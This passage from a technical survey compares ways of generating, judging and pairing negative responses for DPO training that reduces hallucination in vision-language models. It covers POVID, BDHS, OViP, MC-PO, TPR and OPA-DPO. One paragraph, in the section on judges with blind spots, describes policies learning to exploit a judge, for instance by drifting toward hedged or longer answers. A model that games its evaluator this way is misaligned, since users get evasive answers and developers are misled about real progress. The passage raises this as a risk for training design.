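3. The chosen tokens, strung together, form the negative $y_l^n$. Most of them match the preferred response, because the policy keeps receiving the correct text as context.

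Zhou and colleagues illustrate the effect with an image of a knife and a plate. When the image is clear, the model continues the words "There are a knife and" with "plate". With a moderate amount of noise, "fork" becomes more likely, perhaps because forks and knives often appear together in the training data. With still more noise, the model switches to "pixel" and starts describing the noise. The noise must therefore be strong enough to hide the plate but weak enough that a person could still recognise the image.

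The loss combines this negative with GPT-4V's, which is $y_l^t$ below:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{POVID}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\alpha\log\rho(y_w\mid x) - \beta_1\log\rho(y_l^t\mid x) - \beta_2\log\rho(y_l^n\mid x^n)\big)\Big]
$$

Here $\rho$ is the same ratio as in the DPO loss, and $\alpha$, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ weight the three terms.

Because the formula applies a single sigmoid to the whole expression, an old negative can weaken the gradient from a new one. Suppose training has already made GPT-4V's negative so unlikely that its term adds 3 to the margin, while the other two terms are still zero. The sigmoid factor is then 0.05, although the policy has learned nothing yet from the noisy-image negative. Amirloo and colleagues report that POVID's public code instead averages two separate DPO losses, one for each negative. In that version, the factor for the new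 pair would be 0.5, or 0.25 after averaging.

The other consequence is that the formula lowers the probability of "fork" given the noisy image, whereas a user would show the model a clean one. Any benefit for clean images has to come through the parameters that the two cases share. The averaged version, as Amirloo and colleagues write it, scores both negatives with the original image, so it directly changes their probabilities given a clean image.

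### What goes wrong with noise and single tokens

Amirloo and colleagues found the noise level hard to set. A single number of steps (500 by default) applies to every image, but an amount of noise that hides a small plate may barely affect a large bus.

Amirloo and colleagues also found that choosing tokens one at a time can produce nonsense, especially in phrases of several tokens. Suppose the preferred response mentions "a parking meter". After "a", the policy with the noisy image might pick "fire", as the start of "fire hydrant". At the next position, its context is "a parking", so it picks "meter". The negative then contains "a fire meter", an error the policy would almost never make when generating freely. They expect the model to learn little from such phrases because they are already improbable. Such phrases could also do harm because of the squeezing effect.

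Adding these negatives to those from GPT-4V lowered LLaVA-1.6-7B's score on a version of MMHal-Bench from 2.93 to 2.64, whereas Zhou and colleagues reported an improvement for LLaVA-1.5. Amirloo and colleagues attribute the drop to the nonsensical phrases, though they did not test this explanation separately.

### Bias-Driven Hallucination Sampling

Their alternative, Bias-Driven Hallucination Sampling (BDHS), changes both how the policy loses sight of the image and how it writes the negative.

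A vision-language model converts an image into a sequence of embedding vectors, which the language part of the model reads much as it reads words. BDHS leaves the pixels alone and hides some of these vectors. For each vector $i$ it draws a random number $u_i$ between 0 and 1, and it sets the mask to

$$
m_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } u_i \ge \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}
$$

The model can attend only to vectors with $m_i = 1$, so a threshold $\tau$ hides a fraction $\tau$ of them on average. Amirloo and colleagues used $\tau = 0.99$, which leaves about 20 of 2,000 vectors visible. They think such a high value works because LLaVA-1.6 encodes overlapping views of the image and its vectors repeat much of the same information. With the image fully masked, the model still wrote plausible descriptions, but with noise it tended to comment on how blurry the picture was.

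The second change is reference-guided generation. BDHS splits the preferred response into sentences and cuts each sentence at a random point. With most of the image hidden, the policy then writes a new ending for each sentence. If the caption "A woman is talking on a cell phone" is cut after "is", the policy might continue with "sitting on a bench in the park". The phrase makes sense because the policy writes the whole ending itself.

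For the next sentence, the policy receives all the original text before the cut, without the invented bench. The negative therefore returns to the preferred response at the start of every sentence, and the two stay similar in length and style. The policy can also write all the endings in parallel, since none depends on another. One- or two-word answers need a different method, because "yes" often reveals what follows. If the part before the cut starts with "yes" or "no", BDHS swaps that word for its opposite half the time.

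A late cut may leave no room for an error, and the policy may only rephrase the original. BDHS therefore compares the new response with the original using a sentence-embedding model, which turns each text into a vector that represents its meaning. If the cosine similarity exceeds 0.97, BDHS draws a new mask and new cuts and tries again. After five attempts, it lets the policy write the whole response without guidance. This check detects whether the meaning has changed, but not whether the new text is false. If the woman really is sitting on a bench that the original caption didn't mention, BDHS will use a true statement as the negative.

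On the same version of MMHal-Bench, the model scored 2.71 with BDHS's masking and 2.48 when noisy images replaced the masking. Both scores were below the untrained model's 2.75. Masking also did better than noisy images on most of the other benchmarks.

Other methods blank out words, sometimes along with the image. In *Mitigating Low-Level Visual Hallucinations Requires Self-Awareness* (2025), the model fills gaps in a correct answer without seeing the image. *Re-Align* (2025) removes words for objects, attributes and logical relationships, then has the model fill the gaps from an image.

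### Would the model make the same error with the full image?

An induced error is recent, but it may not be one the policy usually makes. The idea behind hiding evidence is that a model relies on associations from its training data when it cannot see the image clearly, and that the same associations cause its ordinary hallucinations. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (2023) provides some support for this idea. When shown distorted images, models more often hallucinated objects common in MSCOCO and objects that often appear with a dining table.

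That work introduced visual contrastive decoding, which reduces hallucination without training. The model predicts each token twice, once from the original image and once from a damaged one, and then favours tokens that the damage makes less likely. This helps only if the damage brings out hallucinations, so tests of contrastive decoding are also relevant to POVID and BDHS.

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, found that adding noise to an image mostly makes a model overlook things. They used POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a given object is in an image, with "yes" the right answer half the time. On one set of MSCOCO questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" 39.2% of the time with clean images and 28.2% with noisy ones, and its accuracy fell from 87.1% to 76.7%. They also asked how many uncut fruits were in an image. The model answered four with the clean image,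 which they count as a hallucination, then three, two and zero as they added noise. In their view, the model had failed to connect the word "uncut" to what was in the image, and hiding more of the image did not reproduce that failure.

Yes-or-no questions may exaggerate the problem, because a model that cannot see an object can simply answer "no". In POVID and BDHS the model has to continue a sentence, so after "There are a knife and" it must name something. But if the induced negatives for yes-or-no prompts mostly deny objects that are present, training against them pushes the model towards "yes", even when the object is absent.

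Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, measured the effect of damage on specific objects. They built 2,000 multiple-choice questions from MSCOCO images, each with options that are in the image and options that are not. For each option $w$, let $\Delta_w$ be its logit with the original input minus its logit with the damaged input. For a true object $g$ and a hallucinated object $h$, they define the contrastive grounding margin as

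$$
\text{CGM}(g,h) = \Delta_g - \Delta_h
$$

and average it over all such pairs in a question. A positive value means that the damage hurts the true objects more, and so tilts the model towards hallucinated ones.

With LLaVA-1.5-7B, image noise gave a positive margin, meaning it favoured the hallucinated objects, on only 41.6% of questions, compared with 60.8% for the 13-billion-parameter version. Two methods that interfere with the image's internal representation did better on the smaller model. SID, which keeps only a few image tokens that receive little attention, reached 74.7%, and AvisC, which also selects tokens by attention, reached 98.3%. These results support Amirloo and colleagues' decision to mask embeddings instead of adding noise, although, unlike BDHS, neither method masks them at random.

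Making hallucinated objects more likely does not necessarily favour the ones the policy usually hallucinates. Chen and colleagues also report logit changes for the hallucinated option that the model ranked highest with the original input. Under SID, hiding tokens raised that option's logit by 0.64 and barely changed those of the other hallucinated options. Under AvisC, all the logits fell, but the top hallucinated option's fell by 16.16 and the others' by only 14.49 on average, so errors that the model was otherwise less inclined to make became relatively more likely. These figures come only from questions where contrastive decoding corrected a wrong answer. This selects cases in which damaging the input raised the leading error's logit relative to the true object's, so the figures probably overstate how well SID targets natural errors.

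Developers can check an induced error more directly by computing its probability with the original image. If "fork" still has a probability of 0.3, the policy is likely to make that mistake in use. If the probability is $10^{-5}$, the negative is fresh, but the policy is almost as unlikely to produce it as an invented one. DPO already computes the full negative's probability when it scores the response with the original image, so checking the changed words takes little extra computation.

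### Ordinary samples

With ordinary sampling, the policy has the same evidence when it generates negatives as it does in use. In OViP, Liu and colleagues sample 16 responses to each prompt from the current policy during training. A separate text model scores each response against a reference answer, and OViP pairs high-scoring responses with low-scoring ones if their scores differ enough. If all the responses are poor, the reference answer becomes the preferred response and the worst sample becomes the negative. OViP stores the pairs in a buffer and updates the policy once it has a full batch of 16.

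Sampling gives less control than BDHS over what differs within a pair. Two sampled responses may describe different parts of an image in different styles, so the hallucination may be a small part of the difference. Amirloo and colleagues also note that samples from the policy don't always provide as strong a signal about hallucination as pairs built for that purpose.

Nam and Jeong (2026), in *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs*, tested how much it matters whether the policy itself writes the responses. In their method, ViPSy, the policy describes an image several times, and an image generator turns each description into a new picture. A judge model compares these pictures with the original and lists the objects they share. The policy then writes eight responses with this list as a hint, and the judge picks the best as the preferred response and the worst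 as the rejected one. In one pair, for a photograph with a single bicycle, the rejected response put the bicycle on the wrong side and added a second one, despite the hint.

When LLaVA-1.5-7B trained on its own responses, its average over five hallucination measures fell from 25.24 to 3.72. When three other models wrote the responses, the averages were between 11.22 and 16.00. Both responses in each pair changed in this comparison, so more learnable preferred responses may have helped as much as better negatives. Nam and Jeong built the pairs before training, so their result supports using the policy's own errors but does not show that the errors must be recent.

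### Temperature and the number of samples

A developer who samples from the policy has to choose a temperature, $T$, which controls how varied the responses are. The model divides its logits by $T$ before applying the softmax. This is equivalent to raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and renormalising.

In the earlier example with four possible answers, the correct answer C had a probability of 0.30, and the errors A, B and D had 0.50, 0.15 and 0.05. At a temperature of 0.2, A rises to 0.93 and B falls to 0.002, so even a large sample would contain almost no errors other than A. At 1.2, A falls to 0.46, while B rises to 0.17 and D to 0.07. A higher temperature therefore reveals more kinds of error but also makes rare errors look more common than they are.

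In long responses, small changes in the risk at each token add up. Suppose that at each of 100 positions the policy chooses between a sound token, with a probability of 0.99, and one that starts a hallucination. At a temperature of 1, 63% of responses would contain at least one hallucination. At 1.2, the risk at each position rises from 1% to 2.1%, and 88% of responses would contain one. If users run the model at a lower temperature, many of these negatives will contain errors those users would seldom see.

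Taking more samples per prompt finds more of the rare errors without distorting their frequency. An error that appears in 5% of responses has a 10% chance of turning up in two samples and a 56% chance in 16. More samples also make a prompt more likely to give a usable pair, which requires at least one good response and one bad one. If the policy is right 30% of the time, two samples give such a pair for 42% of prompts, and 16 samples for nearly all. Once training raises its accuracy to 89%, two samples give a pair for only 20% of prompts, while 16 still do for about 85%. A sample size that is adequate at the start may therefore be too small later.

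These calculations assume independent samples, but repeated wordings make some samples redundant. Liu and colleagues checked for repetition by drawing 16 responses at a temperature of 1.2 at several points in training. The average count, apparently of distinct responses, rose from 14.4 before training to 15.5 after 500 updates. Nam and Jeong found that larger samples made results more consistent across five training runs because the judge had a wider range of responses to choose from. They chose a sample size of eight to balance consistency against the computation required.

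### Turning an error into a negative image

OViP also uses each hallucinated response to create an image for which that response would be correct. Suppose the preferred response describes a man playing a cello, and the negative describes him playing a flute. A text model identifies the difference and writes a short description of a man with a flute. FLUX.1-dev, an image generator, then produces the picture.

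The policy now has two images, the real one $v^+$ and the synthetic one $v^-$, and should find the cello response more likely with the real one. Liu and colleagues add a second loss for this, which also involves the probability of the response with no image, written $\varnothing$:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta_1\big[\log\rho(y_w\mid v^+) - \log\rho(y_w\mid \varnothing)\big] + \beta_2\big[\log\rho(y_w\mid \varnothing) - \log\rho(y_w\mid v^-)\big]\Big)
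$$

The first bracket rewards the policy for relying on the real image, and the second rewards it for assigning the response a lower probability with the wrong image than with no image. But Liu and colleagues set $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ both to 0.1, so the two no-image terms cancel. The remaining loss compares only the two images and is identical to a "base" loss that they test as an alternative. If they also used equal weights in that test, the small difference they report between the two losses can only be random variation.

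The synthetic image is based on a sampled error, so it changes as the policy's errors change. In the paper's comparison, images based on the policy's current errors gave an HRI of 10.88, compared with 9.23 for images based on discrepancies invented by a language model and 9.76 for randomly cropped copies of the real image. The method works better for errors that replace one thing with another than for errors that add something. If the hallucinated response only adds a bench, the synthetic image shows a woman on a bench talking on a phone. The preferred caption, "A woman talking on a cell phone", is still true of that image, but the loss lowers the caption's probability given that image.

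## Judging fresh responses and choosing their partners

A stored negative needs to be labeled only once, since neither its text nor the image changes. If GPT-4V created the negative by inserting an error into a correct answer, no separate labeling is needed. A response sampled from the current policy has no label, and an earlier response's label can't be reused, because a small change in wording, such as "two cups" to "three cups", can make a true description false. Each refresh therefore needs a judge, which can be a person, a model or, for long factual text, a fact-checking program.

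### What a wrong label does

If the judge mislabels a true response as hallucinated and that response becomes the negative, DPO makes a true statement less likely. If the judge misses a hallucination and that response becomes the preferred one, DPO makes a false statement more likely.

DPO tends to give mislabelled pairs a large weight in the gradient. If the policy has already learned to favour the accurate response and the judge swaps the two, the margin is negative and the sigmoid factor rises above 0.5. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) counts pairs with a small margin as difficult and treats a negative margin as a sign of an inverted preference, but a correctly labelled hard pair can also have a negative margin. As a compromise, Yu and colleagues give less weight to pairs with large positive or negative margins, down to half that of a pair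 with zero margin.

Refreshed negatives also become less reliable as the policy improves, even if the judge's accuracy stays the same, because fewer responses contain hallucinations. Suppose a judge correctly classifies 90% of hallucinated responses and 90% of clean ones. When the policy hallucinates in 60% of its responses, about 7% of those the judge flags are actually clean. Once training has cut the hallucination rate to 10%, half of the flagged responses are clean. Meanwhile, the preferred responses become more reliable, as the share with missed hallucinations falls from 14% to about 1%.

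### Two procedures for forming pairs

OViP's judge, the text model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scores each response from 0 to 10 against the reference answer, without access to the image. Its prompt includes a warning that the reference may be incomplete, but also an instruction not to rate a response as very good if it is much more detailed than the reference. A true detail missing from the reference can therefore lower a response's score.

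Liu and colleagues accept two responses to a prompt as a pair if their scores satisfy

$$
r^+ - r^- > \max(\delta,\, 2\sigma_r), \qquad r^+ > 5, \qquad r^- < 5
$$

Here $r^+$ and $r^-$ are the scores of the preferred response and the negative, $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of all the scores for that prompt, and $\delta$ is 3. With whole-number scores, the preferred response must score at least 6 and the negative at most 4. A prompt can give several pairs, but each response appears in only one.

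Yu and colleagues object to judging responses only relative to each other, because the better of two responses may still contain hallucinations, which training would then reinforce. They instead trained a classifier to decide whether a response contains any hallucination. To create its training data, they had DeepSeek-V3, a text model, rate 8,400 responses from LLaVA-1.5-7B on a scale from 0 to 6. DeepSeek-V3 received a reference answer and a list of labelled objects in place of the image. Yu and colleagues labelled responses rated 0 to 2 as hallucinated and the rest as clean, then trained Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct to predict these labels from the image, question, reference answer and response.

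The classifier agreed with DeepSeek-V3 on 90% of held-out responses. This measures how well it imitates DeepSeek-V3, and the classifier could be repeating that model's mistakes.

For each prompt, the policy writes five responses. The one with the lowest hallucination probability becomes the preferred response, and the one with the highest becomes the negative. Their probabilities must fall on opposite sides of 0.5, so Yu and colleagues drop any prompt whose responses are all clean or all hallucinated.

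This example compares the procedures using a hypothetical photograph of a table with two cups, a sleeping cat and a folded newspaper. The prompt asks what is on the table, and the reference answer is "Two cups and a sleeping cat." The scores and probabilities below are invented.

| Response | Accuracy | OViP score | Hallucination probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cups and a cat that is asleep. | Accurate | 9 | 0.06 |
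| Two cups, a sleeping cat and a newspaper. | Accurate, with a detail missing from the reference | 7 | 0.40 |
| Two cups. | Accurate, but omits the cat | 6 | 0.03 |
| Two cups, a cat and a spoon. | Invents a spoon | 4 | 0.75 |
| Three cups, a plate of biscuits and a dog. | Almost entirely wrong | 1 | 0.97 |

The OViP scores have a standard deviation of about 2.7, so the gap between paired scores must exceed 5.5. The widest pair, 9 against 1, qualifies. Among the remaining responses, the widest gap is 7 against 4, which is too small. The policy learns to prefer the full, accurate answer to the one that mentions the dog.

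The classifier's procedure uses the same negative but selects "Two cups." as the preferred response. That answer has the lowest hallucination probability because it gives the least information. DeepSeek-V3's scale distinguished informative from uninformative hallucination-free answers, but Yu and colleagues discarded that distinction when they reduced the ratings to two classes. OViP's judge compares responses with the reference, so it can penalise omissions.

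The procedures differ most when the policy gets every answer wrong. If all five responses mention a dog and score 4, 3, 3, 2 and 1, OViP pairs the reference answer with the response that scored 1, while the classifier's procedure drops the prompt. If the policy hallucinates on a prompt 90% of the time, there is a 59% chance that all five responses will be hallucinated, so this filter removes many of the policy's most persistent errors. Yu and colleagues partly compensate for this with an earlier round of training, in which every preferred response is a reference answer. They also found that including the dropped prompts made hallucination worse.

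Liu and colleagues describe OViP's fallback as a remedy for prompts on which all responses are poor, but in their pseudocode it applies whenever no pair qualifies and at least one response scores below 5. For example, if eight of 16 responses score 8 and the other eight score 2, the standard deviation is 3 and the gap is 6, which equals the threshold but does not exceed it, so no pair qualifies. OViP then uses the reference answer instead of any of the eight good responses.

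### How hard a negative should be

A hard negative is one that the policy has trouble distinguishing from the preferred response. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence*, derive a rule for choosing such negatives from ordinary maximum likelihood. They start with a distribution that weights each response by its implicit reward $\hat r$:

$$
p_\theta(y\mid x) = \frac{\mu(y\mid x)\, e^{\hat r(x,y)}}{Z_\theta(x)}
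$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution that supplies candidate responses, and $Z_\theta$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Raising the likelihood of the preferred response $y_w$ means minimising $-\hat r(x,y_w) + \log Z_\theta(x)$. But $Z_\theta$ is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it exactly. Contrastive divergence, a technique from 2002, approximates the gradient of such a constant with a few samples. With the preferred response and one other sample $y_l$, the loss becomes

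$$
-\hat r(x,y_w) + \log\big(e^{\hat r(x,y_w)} + e^{\hat r(x,y_l)}\big) = -\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)
$$

which is the DPO loss. In this account, a negative is a sample for estimating $Z_\theta$, and the best samples come from $p_\theta$ itself.

Their method, MC-PO, therefore picks each negative from a stored set of candidates with probability proportional to $e^{\hat r}$. Among three candidates with implicit rewards of 0, −1 and −3, it would choose the first about 71% of the time and the last about 4%. It recalculates the rewards as the policy changes, so it chooses a negative less often once training has made that response less likely.

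This supports fresh negatives less than it might seem, because the implicit reward includes the factor $\beta$. In the earlier example, training on C over A cut the probability of error A from 0.50 to 0.03, and A now makes up 25% of the policy's wrong answers. But if the candidates come from the reference model and $\beta = 0.1$, MC-PO would still choose A for 67% of its wrong-answer negatives. The two percentages would match only at $\beta = 1$. At the usual settings, the theory supports negatives that resemble the reference model's errors more than the current policy's.

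*Differential Information Distribution* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a different derivation. If the preferred responses come from the reference model and $\pi^*$ is the policy that training should produce, the ideal negatives follow

$$
\pi_l(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}
$$

How overrepresented a response is among the negatives can be measured by dividing its share of them by its share under the reference model. With $\beta = 0.1$, this ratio is only about twice as high for an error that should become 1,000 times rarer as for a response whose probability should stay the same.

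The experiments with MC-PO used text models of 7 and 8 billion parameters and tested general chat, not hallucination. Always choosing the candidate with the lowest implicit reward gave the worst and most variable results. But negatives that are too similar to the preferred response can also be harmful. When Chen, Liu and colleagues made negatives by switching two tokens in the preferred response, the model trained with DPO won only 1% of comparisons on one benchmark. It won 24% when negatives were chosen at random from a set that included these near-copies, and 29% when they were chosen with MC-PO.

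Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, also found that the worst response makes a poor negative. They sampled 200 responses to each prompt, scored them with a reward model, and compared 21 ways of pairing them on each of four text models. The best negatives usually scored two standard deviations below the mean. Llama-3-8B-Instruct won 48% of comparisons on a chat benchmark after training on these negatives paired with responses two standard deviations above the mean, about three points more than after training on the best response paired with the worst. It won only 35% after training on pairs of two good responses.

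For smaller samples, they recommend using the lowest-scoring of five responses instead. If scores follow a normal distribution, that response lies on average only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, so it is a milder negative than the rule specifies. Yu and colleagues also use the worst of five, and OViP often uses the worst of 16, which lies about 1.8 standard deviations below the mean on average. Both choices are therefore less extreme than taking the worst of 200.

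He, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Reward Gap Optimization for Mitigating VLM Hallucinations*, directly tested how the hardness of negatives affects hallucination. Their method, TPR, splits LLaVA-1.5-7B's responses into single statements and groups them by topic. It then fills the same template twice, using a high-scoring statement on each topic for the preferred response and a low-scoring one for the negative. In a staged version, the negatives use the lowest-scoring statements for the first 60% of training, statements from the bottom fifth of the candidates for the next 20%, and statements from the second-lowest fifth for the last 20%.

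The staged version scored 21 percentage points higher than the basic one on questions about quantities and 36 points higher on spatial relations, but only 5 points higher on whether objects exist. The percentages are consistent with as few as 24 quantity questions and 14 spatial ones, so each of the large gains may come from only five more correct answers. The staged version also generated new data from the updated model after each stage, so some of its advantage may come from fresher negatives rather than harder ones.

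### Matching lengths

Choosing clean responses over hallucinated ones tends to favour shorter responses. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that hallucinated responses were consistently longer and that detecting hallucinations by length alone often worked about as well as more sophisticated methods.

The bias appears even if the policy's error rate per token is the same at every length. Suppose each token has a 1% chance of starting a hallucination, and half of the responses have 50 tokens and half have 100. About 62% of the clean responses will be short, compared with 38% of the hallucinated ones. A policy trained on such pairs can reduce its loss just by writing less. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) deliberately uses this effect to shorten a model's reasoning, sampling two answers to each question and always preferring the shorter one, whether or not it is correct.

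Judges of general quality often have the opposite bias, favoring longer responses. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of clinical answers, found that the winner of a pairwise comparison was usually the longer answer, even when it was no better on safety-critical measures. The direction of the bias therefore depends on what the judge assesses, and a standard penalty on long responses could make hallucination training worse.

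A developer can measure the length gap before training and pair only responses of similar length, or choose pairs so that the preferred response is longer as often as it is shorter. Correcting the loss afterwards may not be enough. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) tested two such corrections against the usual bias towards long answers and found that they had only a limited effect. TPR's shared template avoids much of the problem by giving both responses a similar structure. Responses of similar length can still differ in coverage, since one may fill the space with repetition or vague remarks.

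### Choosing the preferred response

A fresh negative can have one of three kinds of partner. A reference answer from the dataset is usually correct but may be in a style the policy would never use. An expert's correction of the policy's own response stays closer to that response's style but requires an expert's time or a call to a stronger model. The policy's best sample is in the policy's own style, but it may contain errors that the judge missed, and it can't introduce anything the policy never produces.

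This choice may matter more than the choice of negative. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, show that if the two responses in a pair are independent, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

$$
\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)
$$

where $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the distributions of preferred responses and negatives. Changing $\pi_l$ has little effect if it changes only where $\pi_w$ is already small. They also analyse a simple form of refreshing, with fixed, high-quality preferred responses and negatives generated during training, and conclude that it essentially amounts to ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred responses.

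There is a short way to see why. At the first update every pair has the same weight, so the negatives contribute the average gradient of their log-probabilities. If they are unfiltered samples from the policy, that average is zero:

$$
\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0
$$

A judge changes this result. If $H$ is the set of hallucinated responses and the judge lets only its members become negatives, the average is

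$$
\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big|\,y\in H\big] = \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(H\mid x)
$$

The negatives now lower the total probability of hallucinating. Fresh negatives are informative because a judge has assessed them. If the judge guessed at random, they would on average contribute nothing to this first update.

Experiments that change the preferred response provide little evidence about refreshing. Yu and colleagues compared on-policy with off-policy data, but both sets contain the same negatives from the policy. Only the preferred responses differ. The on-policy set uses the policy's own best samples, while the off-policy set uses reference answers. The on-policy set gave better results, which supports using the policy's own samples as preferred responses but does not test fresh negatives against stale ones.

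### OPA-DPO and improbable corrections

Yang and colleagues want to keep expert corrections but make them easier to learn. Their method, OPA-DPO (for "on-policy alignment"), has four steps.

1. The original model answers prompts about images.
2. GPT-4V scores each sentence for hallucination and corrects the wrong ones with as few changes as possible.
3. Ordinary fine-tuning on the corrected responses and the reference answers makes both more probable. This step uses LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the model's parameters.
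4. DPO starts from the fine-tuned model, which also becomes the reference model. The reference answers and the corrections are both preferred to the original responses.

As Microsoft Research's *OPA-DPO* explains, the third step changes the model slightly so that the corrections are close to what it would write naturally.

Yang and colleagues justify this step using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. DPO comes from an objective that subtracts $\beta$ times this divergence from the reward. If a response has almost no probability under the reference model, the divergence goes to infinity when the policy gives it a positive probability, so they conclude that DPO can never learn such a response.

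The conclusion is too strong, because a softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero. Suppose a response has a reference probability of $e^{-100}$, and the policy raises it to 0.5 by halving the probability of everything else. The divergence is

$$
0.5\,\log\frac{0.5}{e^{-100}} + 0.5\,\log 0.5 \approx 49.3
$$

or about 50 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. With $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is about 5 units of reward, which is large but finite. The optimal policy would accept it if the response's reward were 10 units higher than that of the alternatives.

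Correcting a single word is much easier. If the right word has a probability of 0.001 and a reward one unit higher than the other words, the optimal policy at $\beta = 0.1$ gives it a probability of 96%. Yu and colleagues make a related argument, that DPO cannot make a rare response common because it only reweights the reference model by a bounded factor. But in this example the factor is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

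A tiny probability also does not distinguish a foreign response from one of the model's own. Liu and colleagues measured log-probabilities under LLaVA-1.5-7B. The model's own samples averaged −0.90 per token, and negatives from an existing dataset averaged −1.23. At those averages, a 100-token response has a probability of $e^{-90}$ if it is the model's own and $e^{-123}$ if it comes from the dataset. Both are close to zero, but they differ by 33 nats, which corresponds to 3.3 units of reward at $\beta = 0.1$.

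Yang and colleagues also offer an explanation based on gradients. They expect the first update to raise the implicit reward of an improbable response so much that the sigmoid factor falls towards zero and learning stops. But in their own measurements, DPO without the fine-tuning step hardly changed the probabilities of 200 heavily corrected responses. The implicit rewards of those responses therefore hardly changed either, and cannot have driven the gradient to zero. The sigmoid factor could still have fallen because the negatives became less likely.

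A simpler explanation is that DPO moved the model very little at these settings. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the average divergence per token after DPO was 0.039 without the fine-tuning step. When fine-tuning came first, it moved the model by 0.276, and DPO then moved it only 0.025 from the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning's peak learning rate was also 20 times DPO's.

The extra step helps in practice. DPO alone cut the share of AMBER responses with a hallucinated object from 34.7% to 22.6%, and the full method cut it to 11.6%. The model could therefore learn from pairs with unaligned corrections, but less effectively. A developer who refreshes the negatives and asks an expert to correct them would have to choose at each round between repeating the fine-tuning and accepting corrections that are improbable under the policy.

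### Judges with blind spots

A judge that resembles the policy may miss the policy's errors. TPR scores each statement by turning it into a yes-or-no question for a vision-language model, and a model that wrote "three cups" may well confirm that there are three cups. He and colleagues compared LLaVA-1.5-7B as its own judge with a 34-billion-parameter judge. The difference was small on Object HalBench, where training cut the rate of responses with a hallucinated object from 53.6% to 5.8% with the self-judge and 4.0% with the larger one. On the more varied questions of MMHal-Bench, the hallucination rate fell from 51.0% to 44.8% with the self-judge and 31.2% with the larger one. The small model seems able to check whether an object is present but much less able to check other kinds of claim.

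A text-only judge has a different weakness, since it can't see the image. For evaluation, Liu and colleagues replaced the text-only version of GPT-4 that normally grades MMHal-Bench with a model that takes images, because the original made many incorrect judgements. But the judge that labels OViP's training data is a much smaller text-only model.

Repeated training can make the errors that the judge misses more common. Suppose 40% of the policy's responses are clean, 50% contain errors that the judge detects, and 10% contain only wrong colours, which the judge always misses. One in five of the responses that the judge accepts then has a wrong colour. If training eliminates the responses with detectable errors and the other two kinds grow in proportion, 80% of responses are clean and 20% have a wrong colour. The judge now detects no hallucinations, even though wrong colours are twice as common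 as before. Refreshing the negatives more often would not help, because the judge would never select a response as a negative for its wrong colour.

Policies can also learn to exploit a judge's incidental preferences. *RRM* (2024) examined a dataset for training reward models in which about 60% of the preferred responses were the longer ones. Policies trained with a reward model built from this data wrote longer responses than policies trained with one built from data with a better balance of lengths. In hallucination training, a policy might similarly learn to use vague or hedged language that the judge rarely flags. Yu and colleagues instructed DeepSeek-V3 to count expressions of uncertainty and failures to answer as free of hallucination.

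The runs with these judges were too short to show how far such exploitation would go. Yu and colleagues used their classifier for one round of new responses, and OViP made at most two passes through its data. The classifier had learned only from the original LLaVA-1.5-7B's responses, so it might become less reliable as the policy's style changed. In a longer run, a developer could label some of the latest responses and retrain the classifier on them. People or a separate model could also check a random sample that includes responses the classifier accepted.

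## How often to refresh, what to keep and what it costs

A developer who can generate, judge and pair fresh responses still has to choose a schedule, which sets how often the generator gets new weights, how many times the policy trains on each pair, and whether the reference model changes too. Iterative methods often change all three at the end of a round, which makes it hard to separate the effects of each.

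### The refresh loop

The generator is the copy of the policy that writes the responses. In the simplest loop, with $k$ responses per prompt and $B$ pairs per update, the policy trains on each pair once:

```
repeat until held-out results stop improving:
    generator = copy of policy
    pairs = []
    while pairs holds fewer than s * B pairs:
        take the next prompt
        sample k responses from generator
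        judge the responses
        add any suitable pairs to pairs
    for s updates:
        train policy with DPO on the next B pairs
    optional: reference = copy of policy
```

The loop is fully online at $s = 1$, and the dataset is fixed when $s$ equals the number of updates in the run. For values in between, a response is on average $(s-1)/2$ updates old when the policy trains on it, which is 2 updates at $s = 5$ and about 50 at $s = 100$.

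A larger $s$ reduces waiting time, because the generator can answer all the prompts for the next $s$ updates in parallel without new weights. The number of responses to generate stays the same unless the developer samples fewer per prompt or trains on each pair more than once.

### Semi-online DPO

Lanchantin and colleagues compared several values of $s$ using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a text model, on two tasks, neither of which tests hallucination. The first was solving mathematics problems from NuminaMath, where a program checks the final answer. For each problem, they paired a random correct solution from the model with a random wrong one, and they skipped problems where its solutions were all correct or all wrong. The second was answering 1,000 user prompts from WildChat, a set of conversations with ChatGPT. A reward model scored the responses, and they paired the best response to each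 prompt with the worst.

The mathematics columns below give accuracy in percent. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are chat benchmarks in which a judge model compares the tested model's answers with those of another system. Each cell for these benchmarks gives the score with GPT-4 as the judge, then with GPT-4o.

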